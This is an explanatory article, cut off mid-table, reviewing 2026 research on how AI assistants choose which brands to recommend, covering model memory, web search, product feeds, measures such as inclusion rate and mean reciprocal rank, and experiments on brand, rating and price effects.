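# Do AI Product Recommendations Follow Quality, Market Share, Reviews or Fame?

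## How an AI assistant comes to name a brand, and how that is measured

AI product recommendations are the brand and product names that an assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, gives when someone asks what to buy. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learned from an enormous body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. An assistant usually answers a shopping question with a handful of names and a reason for each, rather than the pages of links a search engine returns, so buyers may never notice the firms it leaves out. Researchers in marketing and computer science disagree about whether the choice of names follows the products' quality, their sales, their reviews, what other websites write about them, or how often a name occurred in the model's training text. Most of the evidence dates from 2026, and some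 of it comes from firms that sell "generative engine optimization" (GEO), the service of measuring and raising a client's visibility in AI answers.

### From a request to a short list

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models with the prompt "I am looking for a cordless drill" and limited each answer to five brands. Every answer named DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, although many other firms make drills.

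Buyers choose among the few drills they remember or see on a shelf, rather than weighing every one on sale. Marketing researchers call these few the buyer's consideration set, and it stays small because finding and comparing alternatives takes effort. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes the AI answer as a consideration set that an intermediary assembles and gives to the buyer as text. (Żatuchin also works for Rankfor.AI, a firm that sells visibility measurement.) Shops have always narrowed the choice for buyers too, but from a stock that anyone can inspect. An assistant that answers without looking anything up has no such stock, so nobody can tell which brands were eligible.

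### Memory, web pages and product feeds

The names can come from three places. One is model memory, meaning what a model can produce without looking anything up (researchers call this "parametric memory"). Training stores this memory as billions of numerical weights, not as a list of brands. The weights make some continuations of a sentence, including brand names, more probable than others. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) shows this with Tulu 3, a model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of its training. The earliest copy completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. The phrasing of a prompt can therefore change which brand the same model names. Developers then tune the model further on examples of better and worse answers, which can shift the favoured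 brand again.

Web pages are another source of brand names. In a search-grounded answer, the system fetches pages or product data before the model writes its reply. It seldom searches for the user's exact words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a request into one or more targeted queries, may send more after reading the first results, and may use the user's location and saved memories to write them. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step called "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a study from the visibility firm Aiso, gives an example in which the request "looking for a new mascara" became one query about how to choose a mascara and another about the best mascaras. The search returns pages that match those queries, so a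 brand whose site suits only the original request may be left out.

AI assistants that have a search tool don't always use it. Among 80 real requests to ChatGPT in Tannenbaum's data, 18 of the 23 commercial ones triggered a search, compared with 2 of the 55 informational ones. That sample is small and Aiso assembled it for exploratory work, but search use also varied in other tests. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested three systems with search available on Italian shopping questions. GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of calls, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44%, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, in all of them. When Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a recommendation in each of 42 product categories with web search on, it never searched. An answer from an assistant "with search" may therefore still come from memory. Memory also affects answers that do involve a search, because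 GPT writes its first query before it sees any web results, and that query sometimes already contains brand names.

The remaining source is the product feed, a file in which a shop lists its goods for the assistant's operator. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Lowe's among the retailers that have joined its system, and says that the catalogues of Shopify shops are included automatically. Google also tells merchants that sending feeds to its Merchant Center can help their products appear in AI responses. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires, among other things, a title, a description, a brand, a price and the stock status, while the review count and star rating are optional. None of the required fields records how many units a product has sold or how it performed in a test. OpenAI warns that an eligible product may not be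 displayed.

OpenAI acknowledges all three sources. Its *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists structured data such as prices and descriptions, other third-party content, and responses that the model generates before it considers any new search results. OpenAI gives no weights there and says only that they depend on the request. If a shopper states a budget of $30, for example, the answer will depend more on price. Outside researchers therefore have to infer the weights from the answers. Monaco and colleagues switched search off in half of their main audit, which isolates the influence of the model's memory fairly well. The influence of the feeds is harder to isolate, and the audit was not designed to do so.

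### Open questions and supplied lists

The drill request is an open question because it contains no brands, so the candidates have to come from the model or from whatever the system fetches. Researchers also sometimes supply the candidates themselves and ask the model to choose. Monaco and colleagues did both. In their audit they asked open questions, such as which motorbike insurance to take out, and in their experiment they put five product pages in the prompt, with search off, and asked the model to rank all five.

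A recommendation involves two steps, entry (whether a brand is named at all) and ranking (its position among the brands named). When researchers give the model a list of brands, they can study only ranking, because every brand has already been named. They can measure with some precision whether a famous name lifts a product from third place to second, but not whether the model would have named an obscure firm without the list. An open question covers both steps but gives researchers less control, because they no longer know what information the model had about each brand.

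A study can easily mix the two tasks by accident. Żatuchin's study used 250 questions, of which 50 were comparisons, and 49 of those named brands from the study's own sample, in the form "A vs B for this use". An answer to such a question will almost certainly name A and B, so it is weak evidence of whether either would have come up unprompted. An earlier version of the paper described all 250 questions as free of brand names. The revised paper withdraws that description and reports results separately for the 200 questions that were not comparisons. Search-grounded answers can also mix the tasks, because a fetched article on the ten best drills supplies a list of candidates that the user did not write.

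### Five things a recommendation might reflect

Suppose a brand appears in most answers to the drill question. Five properties of the brand could lie behind that.

Quality is how well the product does its job, which for a drill includes torque, battery life and failure rate, ideally measured in independent tests. Market share is the firm's share of sales in a defined market and period, such as 12% of the drills sold in the United States last year. Reviews are the ratings and opinions that buyers and critics publish, and their number, average score and content can favor different products. Training exposure is how often the brand's name occurs in the text from which the model learned. Developers of commercial models rarely publish that text, so researchers use proxies, such as the monthly Google searches for a brand's name that Monaco and colleagues used as their measure of popularity. Brand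 salience is how readily buyers think of the brand when they are about to buy, which researchers measure with surveys. "Prominence" is a general word for how widely a brand is known or written about, so it can refer to either salience or training exposure, and any claim about it needs to state the measure.

The five factors can differ widely for a single brand, as an imaginary example shows. Fennick made the best-known workshop drill of the 1990s. Hobby forums and digitised magazines mention it constantly, so its training exposure is high, but few people under fifty think of it when they need a new drill, so its salience is low. It still has the second-largest market share in the country because a rental chain buys its drills in bulk, and customers who rent a drill do not choose the make. Its average rating is only 3.4 stars because of a bad batch of batteries, but its quality is high, as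 its current model has just come top in an independent bench test. If an assistant names Fennick in most answers, quality, market share or training exposure could explain it, but reviews and salience could not. If the assistant leaves Fennick out, reviews and salience are the most likely explanations.

Quality, market share, reviews and fame usually rise together in real brands, and this is the main difficulty in telling which of them AI recommendations follow. A drill that works well tends to sell. Drills that sell collect reviews, journalists and hobbyists write about them, that writing ends up in training text, and buyers who have seen the name remember it. Fame can also increase sales, because shops give shelf space to names that customers already know, and an AI recommendation can itself lead people to search for a brand. Żatuchin cites a related pattern that marketing scholars call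 "double jeopardy", in which smaller brands have fewer buyers and those buyers are also slightly less loyal.

Some of this overlap can be measured with figures that Malthouse and colleagues gathered on advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Google search interest and Wikipedia page views for the brands in their study. Online conversation and Wikipedia views have a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and a single common component accounts for about 58% of the variation in all five measures. All five measure attention, so these results don't show how closely quality is related to it.

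So if a study finds that recommendations rise with search volume, they probably also rise with press coverage and online conversation. To separate these effects, a researcher can look for real brands that resemble Fennick or run an experiment that changes only one property. The most common experiment of this kind is the name-swap test, which changes the brand name on a product description and keeps everything else the same.

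### Why visibility is a rate

AI assistants often give different lists when asked the same question twice, which complicates any comparison of their recommendations with sales or reviews. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 responses from the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, running each of 200 prompts 50 times per system and country. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. Only 40 of the 200 prompts concerned products, so the figure is not specific to shopping.

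Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, stayed closer to consumer markets, with Swiss questions about sporting goods, consumer electronics and telecommunications. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five that share three names have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. Across repeats within 24 hours, the average was 0.33 for sporting goods and between 0.46 and 0.48 for the other two markets. (Schulte has a second affiliation, with Aurora Intelligence.)

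Part of the variation arises because a model usually picks each next piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, instead of always taking the most likely. Differences in search results, or experiments that the provider runs on its users, may add to the variation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could not separate these causes because they observed only the finished answers. Whatever the cause, a single answer tells a firm very little about whether ChatGPT recommends it. A better measure is how often ChatGPT recommends the firm across many answers.

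The two main measures are the inclusion rate and the mean reciprocal rank. The inclusion rate is the share of repeated answers that name the brand. The mean reciprocal rank also accounts for the brand's position in each answer. An answer scores 1 divided by the brand's place in the list (1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third), or 0 if the brand is absent, and the measure is the average of these scores. The table shows how both measures are calculated for Fennick and a second imaginary brand, Ardmoor, from five invented answers to the drill question.

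| Answer | Fennick's position | Score | Ardmoor's position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 1.00 | 3rd | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2nd | 0.50 | 4th | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1st | 1.00 | absent | 0 |
| 4 | absent | 0 | 2nd | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1st | 1.00 | 4th | 0.25 |

Each brand appears in four of the five answers, so both have an inclusion rate of 0.80. Fennick's scores add up to 3.50, which gives a mean reciprocal rank of 0.70, while Ardmoor's add up to 1.33, which gives 0.27. Real data show the same pattern. Malthouse and colleagues found five drill brands in every list, so all five have an inclusion rate of 1, and only the mean reciprocal rank shows DeWalt consistently ahead of Bosch and Ryobi.

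The mean reciprocal rank also has a weakness, because it combines how often a brand appears with how high it ranks. A brand that comes first in half the answers and is missing from the rest scores 0.50, as does a brand that comes second every time. Their commercial positions are quite different, so it helps to read the two measures together.

Five answers are also far too few to estimate an inclusion rate reliably. For a rate p over n independent answers, the standard error, a common measure of sampling noise, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At a rate of 0.80, that is about 18 percentage points with five answers and 6 with forty. Identifying the brand that most often comes first can take more answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues report that eight runs are almost always enough to identify the leader when it is at least 40 points ahead of the runner-up. When the gap is 10 points or less,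 eight runs identify the leader only about half the time, and 25 runs do so about three times in five.

Studies use different names for the inclusion rate. Malthouse and colleagues call it brand recommendation probability, Żatuchin calls it category inclusion rate, and Monaco and colleagues call it mention rate. The definitions also differ in small ways that can matter. Malthouse and colleagues count only the first few names on a list (five in their study), whereas Monaco and colleagues count a brand that appears anywhere in the text. Żatuchin leaves empty answers out of the denominator. In the February round, 136 of the 3,750 answers were empty, all from GPT-5.2.

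An answer can also name a brand without recommending it, for example when it warns buyers off Fennick. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) therefore uses a separate "brand recommendation rate", which counts only answers that present the brand as something the user could choose. A recommended brand may still not be the model's final choice. Parikh asked models to name a brand in each category, then to give recommendations, and then to pick one. The brand a model named in the first step appeared in its list of recommendations 83% of the time and was its final pick 31% of the time. Counting mentions also leaves out what the answers claim about a brand. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) gives the example of two brands that each appear in 40% of answers, where the answers describe one accurately but make many unsupported or false claims about the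 other.

All of these measures have trouble with brands that never appear in the answers. A researcher can record an inclusion rate of zero only by listing the firms that could have been recommended, called the competitive set, without looking at the model's answers.

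## The view that models repeat the fame they absorbed in training

A model may recommend the same five drill brands in every answer because names such as DeWalt and Makita occur more often in its training text than those of other drill makers, and it reproduces what is common there. On this view, a recommendation mostly reflects how often a brand appeared in training, and explaining it requires no product tests, sales figures or star ratings. A new drill would then be at a disadvantage however good it was, because the training text is older than the drill.

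### From next-word prediction to a short list

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, and training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens.

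When the same words continue in different ways across the training text, the model's average penalty is lowest if its probabilities match how often each continuation appears. Suppose the training text holds 1,000 passages that begin "for a cordless drill I'd get a". DeWalt comes next in 400 of them, Makita in 250, and Ardmoor, the imaginary brand from the earlier example, in one. The best predictions are 40%, 25% and 0.1%. The quality of the drills can affect these predictions only if people who tried them wrote more often about the better ones.

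Real passages are rarely identical, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. Thousands of reviews, forum threads and adverts link DeWalt with drills in many different wordings. Ten mentions of Ardmoor change the weights very little, and training on other text can undo even that. The model may still describe Ardmoor correctly when a prompt names it, yet never produce the name when the prompt says only "cordless drill". Short lists make this worse for rare brands, because a list of five omits the sixth brand even if it is only slightly less probable than the fifth.

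The mechanism therefore applies most directly to entry, in answers that come from model memory. It fits Monaco and colleagues' finding that much-searched brands keep their advantage when web search is off. It also fits name-swap tests such as those in *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), where a real brand beat nine invented ones in all 670 trials. However, neither study measured training exposure.

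### Counting names in an open training corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models along with their training text, so researchers can count how often a name appears in that text. For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of it. They drew 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) at random from Wikidata, a public database. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, and then counted how often each entity's name and remaining aliases appeared. They kept the 200 entities of each type with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, for a total of 2,000.

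The researchers compared these counts with three other measures of popularity. The first was Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to December 2024, a proxy for public interest. The other two came from two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the direct method, a model scored each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the pairwise method, a model picked the more popular of two entities, and the researchers used the majority choice from three attempts. They turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength s and sets the chance that A beats B at s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

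The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with training exposure. The first three columns of figures are averages over the five types.

| Measure | All entities | Rare entities | Common entities | Products only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 | 0.688 |
| 7B model, direct | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 | 0.580 |
| 7B model, pairwise | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 | 0.645 |
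| 32B model, direct | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 | 0.708 |
| 32B model, pairwise | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 | 0.722 |

This is the most direct evidence for the view because it measures exposure rather than a proxy. The larger model's pairwise judgments follow the counts more closely than page views do, both for products and on average. The rare entities are the most informative because their exposure and public interest diverge, as they do for Fennick. In that group, page views are almost unrelated to the counts (0.101), while the 32B model's judgments are somewhat related to them (0.308).

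However, the correlations for all entities are inflated because Mozafari and colleagues kept the two ends of the exposure range and dropped the middle. A measure that separated the two groups but ordered the entities within each at random would reach a correlation of 0.75. The correlations within each group are more informative, and they are modest. For the 32B model's pairwise judgments, the correlation for products is 0.481 among rare entities, slightly above average, and 0.434 among common ones, slightly below average.

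The comparison also omits how closely the models' judgments follow page views, a figure needed to support the argument. It shows how closely the judgments and page views each follow exposure. Because exposure and page views are strongly correlated, a model that ranks Nike above an obscure shoe brand could be reflecting either.

The biggest limitation is that the OLMo models judged which things were popular and recommended nothing. How often a name occurs is close to a direct answer to "which is more popular?", whereas a request for advice may draw on different passages in the training text. Parikh tested this on untuned copies, called base models, and the browser example, with Firefox in advice and Chrome in a description, came from that test. It covered 16 product categories in which finished models usually recommend a different brand from the one they name first. Phrasing a sentence as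 advice made the brand that finished models recommend more likely in 7 to 10 categories, depending on the base model, and less likely in at most one. This supports a narrower version of the view, in which a model repeats the names that are common in advice. A brand's total count would then be a poor guide to what models recommend, since it includes mentions in text about share prices, lawsuits and football sponsorships.

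### Global brands and American brands

English-language web text contains much more about American companies than about most others. If recommendations follow training exposure, models should favour American brands no matter which country built the model.

An early study, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), compared how models treat global and local brands. It had GPT-4o and three smaller models fill in blanks in sentences about shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. In some sentences, the model chose the adjective. For example, it might choose whether to call shoes from Nike, or from the Nigerian brand Jmofs, "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright". Other sentences gave the adjective, and the model chose the brand. All four models tended to link global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones.

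One of the study's controls replaced brand names with the phrases "global brand" and "local brand", so the rarity of a name could not matter. The link generally became stronger, which complicates the exposure explanation. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.39 when it chose the adjective, and from 0.06 to 0.57 when it chose the brand. The models had apparently learned to favor global brands as a category. That preference may also come from the training text, but from what people write about such brands rather than how often they mention a particular name.

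*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChoiceEval, an audit method that comes closer to real shopping requests. (Four of the seven authors are at Stupid Human and three at the University of Oxford.) GPT-4o wrote 2,070 questions, 23 for each of nine kinds of user, such as budget-conscious ones, on each of ten topics. In March 2025 the team sent the questions, in English and from Sweden, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Newer versions have since replaced all three. The team then took the top five recommendations from each answer and sorted them by where the company is headquartered.

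To compare two regions, the team added 0.5 to each region's number of recommendations to avoid dividing by zero, took the logarithm of the ratio, and averaged the logarithms over the nine kinds of user. The table converts these averages back into ratios for the six commercial topics. A value of 2 means about two American recommendations for every Asian one.

| Topic | Gemini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
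|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 12.7 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Laptops | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Running shoes | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Telecommunications | 36 | 140 | 23 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese model, provides the most important evidence for the exposure view. It favoured American entities over Asian ones by a statistically significant margin in six of the eight topics, which include universities and city breaks. Its tilt is usually smaller than the American models', but it is the largest of the three for running shoes. A bias toward the developer's own country cannot explain why DeepSeek recommends American hotel chains six times as often as Asian ones. Rienecker and colleagues think the main cause is probably training text that is mostly English and centred on America, though they did not test this.

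Fame can also favour Asian firms, since Samsung was all three models' top choice for smartphones. A ratio of 1 would not necessarily be fair, because some regions have more large firms in a market, so the team checked several topics against outside figures. The ten largest shoe companies by global sales include four American, three European and three Asian firms, while the models' top suggestions were mostly American. That ranking covers all footwear, so it is only a rough benchmark for running shoes. China's BYD sells the most electric cars worldwide, yet each model put Tesla in about nine answers out of ten. These comparisons suggest that the models overstate American firms' share of the world market, but they are less useful for deciding whether the models overstate that share in the market where the user shops.

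Another audit seems to show the opposite. *Your LLM Has a Passport* (Betello, Missault and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the United States, Europe and China. According to Monaco and colleagues, it found that the models favoured brands from their own region when ranking shopping items. The two audits may be compatible, because Betello and colleagues studied ranking while Rienecker and colleagues asked open questions. A Chinese model might rarely name a Chinese hotel chain unprompted and still rank it highly when it is on a list. Favouring home brands would also fit the exposure view if Chinese developers train on more Chinese text, but it could equally come from the way they tune their models afterwards.

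### Training text, the language of the question, or later tuning

The answers about mobile networks suggest that the language of the question affects the recommendation. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended Verizon in more than 85% of their answers, and GPT-4o recommended T-Mobile in 93%. The questions came from Sweden, where neither company sells mobile plans to consumers. The models may have treated English as a sign that the user was American. If so, part of the tilt toward American companies reflects a guess about the user, and the same models might recommend other firms to someone who writes in Swedish or Chinese.

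In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested 16 open-weight American, Chinese, French and Canadian models in English, Chinese and Russian. The models classified sentences, for example by whether they described a breach of regulations, and the researchers changed only the company name. Western companies received more favourable classifications than companies from the Global South. Across companies, countries and politicians, the average shift was less than half as large in Chinese (0.085) and Russian (0.088) as in English (0.203), but its direction stayed the same. Prompting in Chinese did not lead the models to classify Chinese entities more favourably.

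That result better supports training text as the explanation than a guess about the user. Aya, one of the Canadian models, adds to the evidence. It learned from text translated from English and showed shifts as large as those in English, so the associations seem to have survived translation. However, the study tested classification, and a model that rates a Chinese hotel chain slightly too harshly might still recommend it to someone in Shanghai.

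A similar tilt appears outside shopping. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 models, including several Chinese ones, on questions whose correct answers vary from place to place. The American answer made up 26% of the answers in the data but 50% of the models' responses. The tilt ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. All large models learn from a lot of web text, so a spread this wide suggests that developers' choices about data or tuning also matter.

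Telling a model where the user lives can change which brand it recommends. In a 2024 study, Kamruzzaman and colleagues told models "I'm from" one of 193 countries and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price. GPT-4o chose the local brand 75% of the time, Llama 3 85%, Mistral 76% and Gemma only 23%. For electronics, however, GPT-4o chose the global brand 98% of the time. Betello and colleagues also found that stating the user's location can shift a model's rankings. The prompt can therefore change a model's preference for famous brands after training. But Kamruzzaman's prompt offered "a local brand" without naming one. When a Nigerian shopper asks an open question, a general preference for local products helps only if the model recalls a name such as Jmofs.

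A complete test would vary the user's language and location separately. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) does this on a commercial search interface, using the location of the IP address that each question comes from. The visibility firm Rankfor.AI funded the work in kind. Because the interface searches the web, differences between languages could also come from the pages it fetches, so the results are weaker evidence about training exposure than results from a model without search would be.

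Later tuning presents a more serious difficulty for the exposure view. A common way to tune a model on better and worse answers is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Parikh followed three open models through each stage of training, two of them from the OLMo families that Mozafari and colleagues used. At every stage he offered the model a list of three brands and measured how often it would choose the brand that finished models typically pick over the one they typically name first. DPO raised that share by 11 to 24 percentage points. (In the smaller OLMo model's sampled answers, the shift came mostly in the next stage, reinforcement learning.)

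The text used for this tuning contained almost no brand recommendations. In 260,000 pairs of OLMo answers, Parikh found only three in which the better answer recommended the brand that models now pick. Repeated exposure to those brands during tuning therefore cannot explain the shift. He suspects that the models that judged the answers passed on their own brand preferences. GPT-4o rated the answer pairs used to tune Tulu 3, and tuning moved Tulu 3's choice 8 points towards the brand that GPT-4o recommends. GPT-4o's preferences may come from its training text, so exposure could still have an indirect influence.

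Tuning does not seem to explain the American tilt well, however. When models pick a different brand from the one they name first, they switch from Tesla to Hyundai and from Walmart to Aldi, but also from Heineken to Sierra Nevada and from Samsung to Google Pixel. These changes follow no national pattern. Elbouanani and colleagues also found that base and tuned models are biased in the same direction. Developers' own products are a partial exception. In Parikh's data, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

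Training text thus explains the evidence on country of origin better than tuning does, while the choice between individual brands depends on both. Researchers could test this directly with OLMo by counting how often each drill brand occurs in its training text and asking the copy from each stage of training the same open question. They could then check whether a brand's inclusion rate follows its count before tuning and stops following it afterwards.

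## The view that models weigh product evidence and use the name to break ties

Training exposure matters most when a model has no other information about the products. Often, though, a user pastes in several listings or the assistant fetches product pages that give a price, a star rating and a number of reviews. On the view in this section, the model then compares the products much as a careful buyer would and uses the brand name only when the comparison is close. DeWalt would beat the imaginary Ardmoor if their listings matched, but lose if Ardmoor's drill had clearly better ratings or a lower price. The name should therefore have a large effect when the evidence is equal and a smaller one as the difference in evidence grows.

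### Experiments that isolate the name

A name-swap test can show causation because only the name changes. If a model picks the same drill more often when it is labeled DeWalt than when it is labeled Ardmoor, over many repeats and against the same competitors in the same order, the name caused the difference. The method comes from hiring studies in which researchers sent employers pairs of job applications that differed in only one detail, such as the applicant's name.

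A name-swap test measures the effect of everything a model associates with a name. The model's training data may include thousands of accounts of DeWalt drills that lasted for years, and the model may be using that information when it favors the name. The test can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of mere familiarity.

A conjoint experiment changes several attributes at once. The researcher invents products and draws each one's rating, price and other attributes at random, independently of one another. Products with high ratings then have, on average, the same prices and the same places in the list as products with low ratings. The effect of a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 is therefore a simple subtraction:

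effect = P(chosen, given 4.7 stars) − P(chosen, given 3.9 stars)

Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect because it averages an attribute's effect over all combinations of the other attributes. In both designs the researcher supplies the candidates, so the results show how models rank the products they are given but not how a product becomes a candidate.

### One real brand among nine invented ones

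For *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou wrote lists of ten skincare products with the same ingredients, the same price, 4.5 stars and 5,000 reviews. Nine brands were invented and one was real (CeraVe, Paula's Choice or EltaMD). They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one product, in English and in Chinese. A model that ignored names would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 valid trials. However, these were unusually strong names. When Chu and Hou asked the same models in English for their top five brands, all three real brands appeared in every list.

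Next, they offered the models one real and one invented brand and varied which had the better specifications. When the invented brand was better, the models chose the real one in only 3.0% of trials overall, and in 1.7% to 4.6% depending on the type of product. That is about the rate of plain error in this task, since the models chose the invented brand in 4.2% of trials when the real one was better.

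Chu and Hou gave the invented brand a lead on one attribute at a time and increased it in steps. They report that it would win half the time with 0.075 more stars, 1.6 times as many reviews or a price cut of 7.3%. They did not test those exact leads, and the published percentages imply that the smallest steps were about 0.1 stars, twice the reviews and 10% off. The invented brand won 6% of trials with equal ratings and 64% with the smallest ratings lead. A straight line between those two results crosses 50% at 0.075 stars. A shop that shows ratings to one decimal place could not display a lead of that size.

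The average also combines very different results across models. With the smallest lead in rating, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Larger leads never raised Claude's figure above 42.5%, so Claude has no tipping point on ratings within the range tested.

Some of this may be inattention to small differences rather than preference for a brand. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave models eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. An earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4, failed to choose that listing in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4o in 71.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. But inattention is a poor explanation for Claude's choices when the rating gap was larger, because the name still seems to have counted for more than the rating.

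The pattern also held for products that are easier to compare than skincare. When specifications were identical, the models always chose Anker among USB cables and Duracell among batteries. When an invented brand had a slightly higher rating, the models chose it over Duracell in 67% of trials and over Anker in 43%. Chu and Hou suggest that Anker has a stronger presence in training data, but they did not measure this.

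### Why "82% product, 1% brand" depends on the design

In *Incumbent Advantage*, product specifications explain 82.4% of the variance in ranking, list position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These figures come from a further experiment with 14,395 valid trials, in which the tested product had high, medium or low specifications. The table shows the tested product's average rank among ten products.

| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
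|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

A factor's share of the variance is the variation in rank associated with that factor divided by the total variation in the experiment, so it depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor. Here, products with high-grade specifications always ranked first, and those with low-grade specifications ranked last or nearly last. Because specifications could move a product through the whole list, they left little variation for the name to explain.

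If one researcher tests an AI model on drills rated from 2 to 5 stars and another tests it on drills rated from 4.4 to 4.6, the first will attribute a much smaller share of the model's choices to brand, even though the model treats names the same way in both tests. If every product had the same specifications, as in Chu and Hou's opening experiment, product differences would explain none of the choices and the name would decide every trial.

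The share of variance explained by brand also depends on the mix of names. The average ranks in the table reproduce the published shares if one in ten tested products had a real brand name and the rest had invented ones. A factor that takes the same value nine times out of ten cannot explain much variance. With the same average ranks and an even split between real and invented brands, brand would explain about 3%.

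The medium row, where the real name made a difference of about four places out of ten, is more useful than the percentages. Shoppers mostly choose among decent products, so this row is probably closer to a real purchase than the other two. The name's effect nearly vanishes when the specifications are clearly good or clearly bad, so the medium row also supports the tie-break view better than the 1.2% does.

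### Ratings, prices and badges

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on twelve models, from small open-weight ones to Claude Fable 5. Baig and Ali work for Fandaqah, a travel company that supplied the computing. Each model made 3,024 choices among five invented four-star hotels near a city centre. A model choosing at random would pick each hotel 20% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from a hotel's chance of being chosen, averaged over the models.

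| Change | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| 4.3 stars instead of 3.9 | +10.1 |
| 4.7 stars instead of 3.9 | +31.6 |
| $189 a night instead of $129 | −21.4 |
| $249 a night instead of $129 | −30.0 |
| Eco-certificate | +11.6 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 |
| Managers reply to reviews | +0.1 |
| Part of an international chain | −1.8 |
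| Listed first instead of fifth | +3.7 |

All twelve models favoured higher ratings and lower prices. A high rating also counted for more when it was based on many reviews, which is sensible because an average of 2,100 opinions is more certain than an average of 45. Other weights are harder to defend, such as that of the eco-certificate, which added 0.2 points for one model and 29.9 for another. One of the three imaginary travellers in the prompts cared about sustainability, which raises the certificate's average effect, but the certificate also helped when the traveller was a family on a budget.

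A hotel lost 30 points when its price rose by $120, or a quarter of a point per dollar. At that rate, the jump from 3.9 to 4.7 stars was worth about $126 a night, and being listed first, which has nothing to do with the hotel, was worth about $12. Like the variance shares above, the comparison between rating and price depends on the ranges tested. Their effects look equal because the prices ran from $129 to $249 and the ratings from 3.9 to 4.7, and a narrower range of prices would have made price look less important.

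This experiment supports the claim that models weigh product evidence, but it did not test whether they use the name to break ties. The hotels had neutral names such as Hotel Marlowe, and "chain" was only a line on the card, so no model had to choose between a Marriott and an unknown hotel. The models' explanations of their choices are no substitute for such a test. One model mentioned brand or affiliation in 55% of its explanations, although affiliation had almost no effect on the panel's choices.

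Allouah and colleagues tested three models from 2025 as shopping agents, which buy products on a user's behalf. (Allouah and one co-author work at MyCustomAI, and the others at universities.) Their mock shop displayed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, randomly changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored" to random products. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

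The team analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score U, the weighted sum of its attributes. The chance of buying a product is its e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products. Adding b to one product's score therefore multiplies its odds by e^b. Claude's weight for ratings was 4.913 per star, so an extra 0.1 stars multiplies the odds by e^0.4913, or 1.63. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those by 1.63 gives a chance of 15.4%. The table shows how three changes affect such a product.

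| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
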